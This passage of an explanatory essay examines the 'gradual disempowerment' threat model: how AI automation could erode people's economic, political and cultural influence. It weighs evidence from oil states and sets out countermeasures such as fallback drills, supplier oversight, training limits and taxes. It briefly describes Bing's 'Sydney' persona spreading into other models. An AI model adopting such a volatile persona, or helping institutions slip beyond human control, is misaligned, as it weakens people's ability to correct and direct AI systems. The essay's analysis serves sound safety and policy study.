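Inequality on this scale need not cause poverty. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in their extreme scenario the economy gains almost three times what cognitive workers lose, so the winners could compensate them and still be better off. A person could also live on her own capital, but at that scenario's return of 8.3% a year she would need about £360,000 to receive £30,000 a year. Most people have far less, and without wages they would depend on relatives or the state. Those who did own enough would still depend on AI, because their dividends would stop if the machines stopped working.

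Ownership also differs between countries. A country that depends on call centres and clothing factories mainly sells its people's labour. If foreign firms automated that work, the income would go to the owners of the machines, most of whom would live abroad, where the country could not tax them.

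## What happens to political power when states and firms need fewer people

A government that needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army has good reasons to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, even if it never holds an election. Those reasons would weaken if AI systems did the work. Several researchers argue that people could then gradually lose control of their economies and governments, even if nobody tries to take it from them.

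### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make this case in a position paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today for two reasons. The first and more obvious is explicit control, since people can vote a government out or stop buying a product. The second is that these systems can't run without people. Firms have to pay workers, who spend their wages on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and even a dictator needs police officers who follow his orders.

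AI would first reduce how much firms and governments need people. Each firm or ministry that replaced its staff would have a sensible reason to do so, and those that refused would fall behind. The control people have through spending and voting would then weaken too. Shoppers without wages have little influence over what firms make. Voters could still elect a new government, but its ministers might depend on automated systems that no official could explain or overrule, and citizens could no longer back up their votes by going on strike.

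Christiano and Critch described similar outcomes, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require any AI system to seek power. They think such an outcome could occur even if every system did what its designers intended.

As wages shrink relative to output, people direct less of what the economy produces, and more of it goes to what AI-run firms need. Cognitive work would be cheap, but goods that require a lot of land or energy could become expensive. Someone might have endless virtual entertainment and still struggle to pay for housing. Markets might also move too fast for people to take part in economic decisions at all.

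Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers. In South Korea and Taiwan, authoritarian governments invested in education, and both countries became democracies within about two generations. Authoritarian rulers also have to worry about uprisings and coups. An army of machines would refuse to fire on a crowd only if someone had built it to do so.

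Culture has always needed people to pass it on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit would no longer hold if AI systems could create ideas and spread them among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Conversations with it went viral and ended up in the training data of later models, and users found that a few lines of prompting could make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The example is only partial, since people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney funny or alarming.

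A change in any of these areas can speed up changes in the others. Suppose a government proposes a tax on automation to protect jobs. The most automated firms have the most money to lobby against it, and they may also run the AI assistants that most voters use to follow the news. If the proposal fails, more jobs disappear, and unions have fewer members and less money when the next proposal comes up. The government may then raise money more easily from the automated firms than from the remaining workers, which gives it a reason to protect the firms.

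### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for people losing influence while living well, and "absolute disempowerment" for people losing the means to live well. The table applies this distinction to each area.

| | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | People are richer than today but direct a shrinking share of output. | AI-run firms outbid people for land, food and energy. |
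| **State** | Public services improve, but citizens have little say in them. | The state neglects or represses citizens, who cannot resist. |
| **Culture** | Human art flourishes in one corner of a mostly machine-made culture. | Machine-made culture stops benefiting people or actively harms them. |

They point to Indigenous peoples in North America as an example of relative disempowerment in culture. Modern tools and media have helped many Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people, but these peoples' cultures have little influence over the countries they live in.

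Some people might accept having relatively less power in exchange for wealth and leisure. But they would then depend on the goodwill of whoever, or whatever, was in charge, and could do little if that goodwill ended. Because keeping people alive and comfortable takes a lot of resources, Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could end in human extinction.

The loss of influence would also have to be permanent to count as a catastrophe of that kind. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the permanent disempowerment of people who survive has two conditions: a loss of meaningful influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it. A country that hands most decisions to AI for ten years and then takes them back has met only the first.

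### Two government budgets

The state's need for taxpayers is the easiest part of the argument to quantify. Suppose two countries each have 10 million adults and spend £100 billion a year. In the first, each adult pays £8,000 in taxes on wages and purchases, and thousands of ordinary companies pay the remaining £20 billion. In the second, machines do most of the work, each adult pays £2,000, and four AI firms pay £20 billion each.

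| Who stops paying for a year | Revenue lost in the wage-funded country | Revenue lost in the AI-funded country |
|---|---|---|
| One adult in ten | 8% | 2% |
| All adults | 80% | 20% |
| One AI firm | – | 20% |

In the AI-funded country, a single firm can damage the budget as much as the whole adult population can. A strike would also cause less disruption, because machines would keep the trains and hospitals running.

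A government's source of revenue affects how much it gains financially from helping people. Suppose both countries tax wages at 30% and spend £1 billion on schools. In the wage-funded country, the schooling raises pupils' later wages by £4 billion, so the government gets back £1.2 billion, more than it spent. In the AI-funded country, the same schooling raises wages by only £1 billion, so the government gets back £300 million. That government has no financial reason to pay for the schools, though it may still do so because voters want them.

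The AI firms' power has limits too. A firm can't quickly move its data centres abroad, and the government can use police and courts against it. The firm has more bargaining power if the tax office also runs on its software, because it could then interrupt the collection of everyone else's taxes. If the government seized all four firms, it would no longer have to bargain with them, but whoever controlled the machines would then need neither the firms nor the public.

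No large economy is close to the second budget. In 2022, taxes on company profits averaged 11.5% of government revenue across OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. Even in the extreme scenario for 2030 described earlier, workers receive 45% of national income.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares a country funded by AI with states funded by oil. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten the position of those in charge. A government funded by oil can neglect its people's education and still be rich. Economists call the poor record of many such countries the resource curse.

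Drago and Laine expect the AI version of the resource curse to be worse than the oil version. Oil runs out eventually, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, but AI would keep improving. An oil state also needs soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace. A government that taxed its AI firms heavily to support its people could fall behind rivals that did not.

They also give older examples of technology changing who holds power. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons and chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power spread more widely. On this view, modern democracy depends partly on an industrial economy that happens to reward educated and free people.

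Drago and Laine's own evidence shows that such pressures don't determine the outcome. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout. Between the early 1970s and 2010, infant or child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute generous welfare in states like Oman to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove that fear.

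### Does oil weaken democracy?

The comparison depends on the evidence about oil, which political scientists have disputed for 25 years. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) analysed 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that exported more oil were more authoritarian, inside and outside the Middle East, after allowing for differences such as income and religion. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not.

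Ross tested three explanations and found some support for each. The first is that oil money lets a government keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people demand less from it. The second is that oil money pays for police and soldiers. The third is that it makes a country rich without the education and new kinds of work that usually come with growth. The tax explanation is closest to the two budgets above, but some people doubt it. Ross quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the region had provoked revolts but hardly ever demands for democracy.

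Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, rejected the finding. A country may have both oil and a dictator for reasons that go back centuries, so comparing it with a country that has neither can wrongly suggest that oil caused the dictatorship. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, with data going back as far as 1800, and found no sign that reliance on oil or minerals undermined democracy. The published version (2011) attributed the earlier results mainly to lasting, unmeasured differences between countries.

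Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with the same data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. They found no strong curse before the 1970s. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries that produced at least $100 worth per person a year, and at five times the rate of those that produced at least $500 worth. They argue that this changed because governments took over the oil fields in the 1970s and began to receive profits that had mostly gone to a handful of Western companies.

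Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* narrows the claim further, finding that the curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula and that oil may even have helped democracy elsewhere in recent decades. Mexico and Indonesia, both large oil producers, became democracies around the end of the last century. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it.

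Norway is the usual counterexample. Ross ranks it 16th among the states most reliant on oil exports, between Syria and Iran, yet it remained a democracy and saved its oil income in a fund now worth over $300,000 per citizen. It had been a stable democracy with honest, capable officials for decades before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse*, which discusses both Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo, objects that the two countries differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference.

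These studies offer stronger support for a warning about dictatorships than for one about democracies. Most of them are about whether authoritarian states become democratic, and there is only weak evidence that oil money destroys established democracies. Andersen and Ross's explanation also suggests that the effect of AI would depend on who collected the profits. A government that took most of them would resemble an oil state after the 1970s. In many countries, however, the profits would go to foreign AI firms, and the government would still have to raise money at home from people who earned less.

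Oil is also a weak test because oil states never stopped needing people, and no rich country has yet been able to do without most of its population. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut off most of Iran's exports, and the following February the army declared itself neutral and the monarchy fell. The Shah would have had a better chance with fully automated oil fields and an automated army. Norway still needs its people too, since oil provides only about 30% of the government's revenue.

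### Votes, property and AI advisers

Some critics of the gradual disempowerment argument point out that people would keep their votes. Pensioners do little paid work, but democratic governments spend heavily on them, which counts strongly against the idea that governments neglect anyone who stops being useful. If a quarter of adults are pensioners and 80% of them vote, compared with 60% of everyone else, they cast 31% of the votes. But pensioners live among workers who pay for their pensions, love some of them and expect to become pensioners themselves. If nobody worked, voters would have only elections to rely on. Elections might be enough in a country with independent courts and a long record of defeated leaders leaving office, but they would offer little protection where rulers can already ignore the result.

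Citizens of the Gulf monarchies receive generous benefits but have little say in government, which is close to relative disempowerment. The foreign workers who do most of the labour there have even less say, although the economy could not run without them. Their visas often depend on their employers, which makes it hard for them to refuse work. Being needed protects people only if they can refuse to work, so Kulveit and colleagues probably overrate how much protection it gives.

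People would also keep their property. Retired people live on savings, and a whole population could do the same if it owned shares in the automated economy or received money from taxes on AI firms. This is a good answer, at least for a few decades, to the claim that people would become poor, but it is a weaker reason to think they would keep their influence. New firms may create most of the wealth before ordinary savers can buy shares in them, and property is secure only while courts and police protect it. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that a king may legally own everything and still end up as a figurehead. He added that keeping people alive would be very cheap and that owners might well keep their rights. The example of kings is better evidence that owners could lose power than that they could lose property, since several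 European royal families lost their power but stayed rich.

Another objection is that AI systems which served people well would prevent all this. They could warn voters early, explain what a new law would do and negotiate for people who can't afford a lawyer. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the paths in the paper still rely on misaligned AI, even if no system deliberately seeks power, and that they are much less worrying than paths where one does. A co-author replied that this depends on what "aligned" means. The problem remains if it means that a system does what its developer wants. It would be solved if "aligned" means that AI systems reliably carry out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, but nobody knows how to build such systems.

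In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats gradual disempowerment as the default even if developers align AI to its users, and thinks people would be unlikely to survive it for long. In this forecast, he assumes that users would keep handing over power even when their own AI systems warned them not to.

Good advisers are a strong answer to the claim that people would fail to notice the change or organise against it. But they can't restore bargaining power that people have already lost, since strikes are ineffective if machines do all the work. Their help would therefore be most useful early, while governments still needed workers and taxpayers.

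### How many things have to go wrong

People would permanently lose their influence only if five things happened: AI became cheaper than people in nearly every role, including policing and war; firms and governments replaced people with it; elections and other explicit controls weakened; people failed to react in time; and they were unable to recover afterwards. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 33%. At 50% each, it would be 3%.

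Kulveit and colleagues' main claim is that each of the five events makes the others more likely. For example, people who have lost their jobs have less money to fight a change in the law. The probability that all five happen could therefore be well above what it would be if they were unrelated, but nobody has good estimates for any of them.

Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* argues that, in scenarios where AI seizes power, showing that AI would gain power does not by itself show that people would lose it. The same is true when institutions automate. An AI system that runs a hospital has great influence over patients' lives, but the patients may have more control over their own lives than before if they are healthier and can choose another hospital. The argument that automation leaves people powerless is most convincing where they have no alternative.

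Another weakness of gradual scenarios, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that they assume technology advances without interruption. A war, a financial crash or a shortage of chips could stop the process halfway. This is a good objection to any claim that the outcome is inevitable, because a long interruption would give people time to rebuild skills and pass laws. The objection is weaker where dependence has already built up, because a country that had lost its trained officials would still lack them during a chip shortage.

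Researchers also disagree about how much influence ordinary citizens have now. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published a study of 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that majorities generally lose when they disagree with economic elites or organised interests. Other researchers dispute how often majorities and these groups disagree. If Gilens and Page are right, votes alone are a weaker defence than the pensioner example suggests. Their result also casts doubt on the claim that being needed gives people much influence, since American workers were needed throughout those years.

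### Attempts to model the process in 2026

Researchers proposed several models in 2026, but none measured whether a society was losing control. The most precise concerns a single person. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines her disempowerment as

*V*(alone) − *V*(with advice),

where *V*(alone) is what she could have achieved without an AI adviser, and *V*(with advice) is what she can expect to achieve as her relationship with it develops. Both use the goals she had at the start. If a saver could have reached 100 alone but reaches only 90 with the adviser, the index is 10. If the advice takes her to 120, the index is −20, so following advice doesn't count as a loss in itself. Under the paper's assumptions, what she could still achieve by ignoring the adviser also declines as its influence over her grows. The model leaves out the possibility that the adviser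 changes what she wants, which is the main concern about culture.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), the study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, suggests how individual cases could add up. Teams of people and AI might produce work that reflects the people's values less well than work the people would have done alone. If those teams were also cheaper and faster, they would win more business, and a growing share of the economy's output would reflect nobody's values very well. The study did not test whether this happens in markets, and it describes the process in Kulveit and colleagues' paper as more permanent and structural than anything in a single conversation.

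*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests that governments would keep responding to visible emergencies, such as the collapse of an industry, while neglecting people's slower loss of their economic role. Elections would continue, but representatives would mostly approve what algorithms recommended. The paper presents this as a scenario spanning about thirty years and offers no data for its timing.

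*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture changes first, because people's values shape how they vote and what they regulate. Its evidence is that social media recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. This claim is less settled than the paper implies. In large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, researchers changed how users' feeds worked for three months and found little effect on the users' political attitudes. Three months may be too short to detect slow cultural change, and AI companions could influence people more than a feed does.

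Governments already publish some figures that would test the argument more directly. Drago and Laine suggest tracking where tax revenue comes from, and would take it as a sign of the intelligence curse if rich democracies' budgets began to look like those of oil and mining states. Another useful figure is the number of people a government needs to run its army, police and tax offices. Neither figure measures citizens' influence, but if the share of revenue from taxing citizens and the number of staff both fell steeply, fewer people could make a government listen by refusing to cooperate.

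## Measures to keep dependence reversible and share the gains

Firms and governments can keep the ability to stop an AI system if they pay in advance for the people, equipment and contracts they would need without it. Taxes and public ownership address the separate problem of who receives the income from automation. Hardly anyone has tried these measures on AI at scale, so most of the evidence comes from aviation, electricity, banking and oil.

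### Practising without AI

An employer can slow the loss of skills by having staff do some of their work without AI. In the insurance office, a claim costs £30 to settle by hand and £11 with AI. If handlers settled one in twenty of the 400 daily claims by hand, the office would pay an extra £380 a day. Settling one in five by hand would cost an extra £1,520 a day.

Airlines already do something similar. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised them to encourage manual flying when conditions allowed, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in handling errors. Pilots also practise emergencies in simulators.

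Nobody knows how much practice a doctor or a claims handler needs to stay skilled. In the simulation by Park and colleagues, doing a fifth of tasks without AI preserved only part of people's skill. Periodic AI failures raised final skill by a factor of 2.7, so planned interruptions might help too, but these results come from equations, not a trial.

If the AI does better work than the staff, customers or patients get worse results when staff work without it to keep up their skills. Based on the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, if less experienced doctors worked without AI in one examination out of five, they would miss polyps in about 1.5 more patients per hundred. A hospital could avoid this by having doctors practise on recorded examinations, or search for polyps themselves before switching on the AI for a second look, though both take extra time.

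### Testing the fallback

Skilled staff are not enough if nobody knows where the forms are or who can authorise a payment. Power companies have a useful model for finding such problems. After a total blackout, most power stations can't restart, because their pumps and controls need electricity. Grid operators pay a few "black-start" stations to stay able to start without outside power. North American reliability rules require a test of each station at least every three years and a written plan for restoring the grid.

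The insurance office could switch off its AI for a day, settle real claims by hand and record what went wrong. With 15 handlers left, a 60-day stop would cost it about £2.5 million. If the drill led to repairs that halved the recovery time, the cost would fall to about £630,000. If the chance of such a stop is 5% a year, the improvement is worth about £95,000 a year, which is the most the office should pay for it when counting only its own losses.

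A backup can fail for the same reason as the main system. The Wall Street Journal reported that during the Texas freeze of February 2021, most of the state's primary black-start generators, which are meant to restart the grid after a total blackout, were out of action at some point. A test on a mild day would not have revealed this weakness, and a one-day drill cannot show whether tired staff could keep going for two months.

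Manual services could not match a superintelligence, but a drill in which staff work without the AI could show which functions people need most, such as paying wages or dispensing medicines, and whether staff could keep basic versions of them running.

### Several suppliers and portable workflows

A second supplier reduces the cost of switching and the first supplier's bargaining power. Form3, which processes payments for banks, says in The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* that it runs its service on several companies' clouds at once, so payments continue if one cloud fails.

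Spare capacity gets cheaper as the number of suppliers rises. If a firm uses two cloud providers and one fails, the other must carry all the traffic, so the firm pays for twice the capacity it normally needs. With three providers, the remaining two must each carry half, so the firm pays for one and a half times what it needs.

AI models are harder to switch than rented computers, because developers have to retest their prompts on each new model. A firm can prepare to switch by keeping its prompts, data and test cases in its own files and sending a small share of real work to a second model. The test cases are especially valuable because they let staff check a replacement quickly.

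Two suppliers give little protection if both use the same model or data centre. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey found third-party AI in 53% of the systems that matter most to a firm's business. To find out whether two products share a model, a bank would have to make its software suppliers disclose which models their products use.

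### Limits on what people may delegate

A law or company policy can reserve some decisions for people. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A benefits office could similarly let software approve applications but leave every refusal to an official.

Suppose the software would refuse a quarter of the office's 400 daily applications. At 15 minutes each, four officials could decide those 100 cases, while checking all 400 would take 15 officials. The four would also stay in practice on hard cases. A rule that officials must make any decision against a claimant would have covered every debt that Robodebt raised automatically.

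Limits on delegating decisions to machines should depend more on whether people can reverse the delegation than on how many decisions the machines make. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone doesn't disempower people who keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A city could safely let software time all its traffic lights if engineers can return them to fixed timings within an hour.

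Even if a decision is reserved for officials, they may approve the AI's recommendation without reviewing it when their office is short of staff. Officials can also make bad decisions themselves, as they did in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. Limits on delegating decisions to AI therefore require enough staff and a working appeals process.

### Financial rules for critical suppliers

A single bank has little power to make a large cloud company improve its safeguards. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives regulators part of that job. It also requires financial firms to report serious incidents, test their resilience and plan how they would leave an important supplier.

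Three EU authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, can designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the first designations. The authorities collected the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. They then assessed each supplier's importance to the financial system, its part in essential functions and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers could respond before the final decision. In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

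By early December 2026, EU financial regulators had not designated any specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, for supervision. Marc Andries, a director of the oversight programme, said AI companies wanted to join and would probably meet the criteria in future, but he gave no timetable, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*.

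The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury can designate a supplier if disruption to its services could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names the first four, which belong to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Their oversight began on 13 July 2026. The Treasury later added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. According to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, a parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury in January to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. However, none of the nine suppliers is a specialist AI developer.

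If the EU designated an AI developer as a critical ICT third-party provider, the company would have to analyse its risks every year, report regularly and accept on-site inspections, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. Its overseer could also investigate it, recommend changes and, in some circumstances, impose financial penalties (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026).

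In the UK, the developer would have to submit a yearly self-assessment and attend a yearly review meeting, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. It would also have to follow rules on governance and supply chain risks. UK oversight covers only services that are systemic for finance, so it would probably not apply to training new models for other uses.

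The EU programme started with about 30 supervisors, fewer than two for each designated supplier. British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover their own oversight costs, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

There is good reason to supervise suppliers, but little evidence yet that it works. The first annual report under DORA attributed a third of technology failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). In October 2026 a Google Cloud outage disrupted several European financial firms for hours, and in November a Microsoft outage lasted 24 hours. Both companies were already on the EU list. The outages show that banks still need their own fallbacks, which both regimes leave them responsible for, although two outages in the first year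 of supervision don't prove that it fails.

Enforcement may be the harder problem. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that EU regulators may have limited control over American cloud companies. As a last resort, DORA lets national authorities order financial firms to suspend or end their use of a supplier. A supplier has little reason to fear that order if banks could not operate without its services. DORA also covers only finance, so it does not protect a hospital or tax office that relies on the same AI model.

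### Restricting training while existing systems keep running

Barnett proposes restricting new training while letting people keep using existing systems. Hospitals and banks would miss out on future improvements, but they wouldn't have to replace anything they already use. The losses from interruption would therefore be much smaller than in a general shutdown, so the stopping rule would justify acting at a lower probability of disaster.

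States would ban training runs above a set amount of computing. They would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as they left the factory, and let other countries verify these measures. Training is easier to monitor than use, because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run the finished model.

Better algorithms would make the limit less effective every year. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips to train today, after two years it would take about 11,000 at the slower rate and about 28 at the faster one. His plan would therefore also restrict some AI research, although such restrictions are difficult to enforce.

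Limiting the disruption also depends on trust. If states doubted the monitoring, Barnett writes, they might have to disconnect their chips and let rivals inspect them, which would stop existing systems too. He sees a partial precedent in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites, but doubts that today's leaders would accept similar terms for AI.

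He recommends cheaper steps in the meantime, such as putting location trackers in new chips and requiring AI companies to report their systems' abilities and any incidents. He also suggests selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers and having them rent computing from cloud companies instead, because chips in a few large data centres are easier to track. This conflicts with the operational measures above, because those buyers would depend more on the cloud companies and could no longer run a model themselves during an outage.

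### Taxing capital and computing

Governments that rely on taxing wages will need other revenue if labour's share of income falls a long way. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood find that consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue while AI is replacing human workers, since owners of capital also pay them when they spend. They add that if autonomous AI systems later used a growing share of output, human consumption would be too small a tax base, and governments would have to tax the AI systems.

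Korinek and Lockwood treat that second tax as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to catch from a growing population. Suppose a stock of machines grows by 20% a year before tax. A government that takes 15% of the stock each year at first raises three times as much as one that takes 5%. But the stock then grows by only 5% a year instead of 15%, so after about 12 years the lower rate brings in more each year. The best rate depends on how much people value income now over income later.

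A tax on capital income could fund a universal payment now. The calculation below assumes a 10% tax on top of existing American taxes. GDP and depreciation (the wear on buildings and machines) are 2024 figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. The number of adults comes from the Census Bureau's 2024 population estimates, and the 60% labour share from the economic scenarios by Korinek, Jones and colleagues.

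| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| GDP | $29 trillion |
| The 40% that does not go to workers | $11.6 trillion |
| After subtracting about $4.8 trillion of depreciation | $6.8 trillion |
| Revenue from a 10% tax | $680 billion |
| Payment to each of 267 million adults | about $2,550 a year |

A 10% tax on capital income would pay each recipient about $210 a month. Matching the official 2025 poverty guideline for a person living alone, $15,650 a year, would require a tax of about 61%. In the extreme scenario for 2030, capital income is 81% higher than without AI. If capital income in this calculation rose by the same proportion, the 10% tax would pay about $4,600 a year, and a 34% tax would reach the poverty guideline.

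These figures are upper limits. Some of the income is rent that homeowners notionally pay to themselves, which is hard to tax, and companies would move some profits abroad. Owners might also invest less, and in the same model scarcer capital lowers wages.

A tax on computing would act more directly on automation. In Restrepo's model, a worker's wage is limited by the cost of the computing that could replace her, so a 25% tax would raise the accountant's maximum wage from £20 an hour to £25. Data centres are also easier to find than profits, and a government that tracked chips for safety reasons would already know where the data centres were.

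But the tax would fall equally on a hospital that uses AI to help its doctors and a firm that uses it to replace clerks. The economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, governments do better to tax what people consume than the inputs firms use to produce it. Developers could also avoid the tax by building their data centres in a country without it. The tax is therefore easier to defend as a way to slow automation than to raise money.

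### Public funds and universal payments

A public wealth fund owns shares in companies and pays citizens part of the return. The government needs to buy the shares early, because it will get much less for its money once AI has made them expensive. Norway's budget rule allows its government to spend 3% of its fund a year. At that rate, a fund would need about $85,000 per American adult, or almost $23 trillion in total, to pay each adult $2,550 a year.

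Alaska has paid most residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had not reduced overall employment, though more people worked part-time. Larger payments had more effect in an American experiment studied by Eva Vivalt and colleagues, which gave 1,000 people with low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients were about 2 percentage points less likely to work than a comparison group that received $50 a month, and worked a little over an hour less each week. The lost work would matter less if machines produced nearly everything.

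Neither result shows that such payments would survive a political dispute. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Residents could at least vote against him, but if people had lost most of their political influence, the security of a fund in their name would depend entirely on the government that managed it.

Sharing the gains can also deepen dependence. Citizens whose income came from AI companies would lose money if their government restricted AI, just as pension savers would now. A fund could reduce this conflict by holding land and shares in many industries, but in a highly automated economy most of those would depend on AI too. Payments also protect people only from poverty and do not prepare them to manage if AI systems stop working.

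### Who pays for precautions

Suppose a bank can maintain a manual payment service for £1 million a year. The service saves the bank an average of £600,000 a year in outage losses and saves its customers and other banks £900,000. The total benefit is £1.5 million a year, but the bank loses £400,000 a year by providing the service. A rival without such a service can charge less, and it still benefits if the first bank keeps making the payments it owes during an outage.

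Governments can correct this by requiring every bank to keep a fallback, or by sharing the cost. Electricity customers pay for black-start stations through their bills, so no power company bears the expense alone. Making firms liable for the damage their outages do to others would also help, though courts may struggle to divide blame between a bank and its AI supplier.

Countries have the same problem, but with no government above them. Barnett notes that a state that slows its own AI development risks falling behind its rivals, and concludes that lasting restraint requires international verification. Fallback capacity is easier for a country to justify on its own. A government that could run its tax offices and hospitals without a foreign AI system would have more bargaining power over the supplier, whatever other countries did. Regulators have also begun to cooperate on overseeing critical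 suppliers, and the EU and UK authorities signed an agreement to do so in January 2026.

### The benefits that caution could forgo

Heavy precautions could do more harm than the failures they prevent. If restrictions held growth to 2.4% a year instead of 5.4%, the rates for 2030 in the modest and substantial scenarios, the economy would be about 13% smaller after five years. Patients would wait longer for new treatments. A rule that every insurer must keep a full manual workforce would cancel most of the savings from AI and might drive out small insurers, leaving customers with less choice.

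Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should make society more resilient instead of restricting who can develop AI. They think drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, partly by concentrating control in a few companies. Barnett would answer that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

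Their disagreement is mainly about restricting development, and some cheaper measures would be useful on either view. A register of AI suppliers, a yearly drill and a tested backup model cost little compared with the outages they could shorten. Governments could reserve expensive requirements, such as keeping permanent staff who can do the work manually, for services like payments and emergency care, where even a few days without a substitute would do serious harm.
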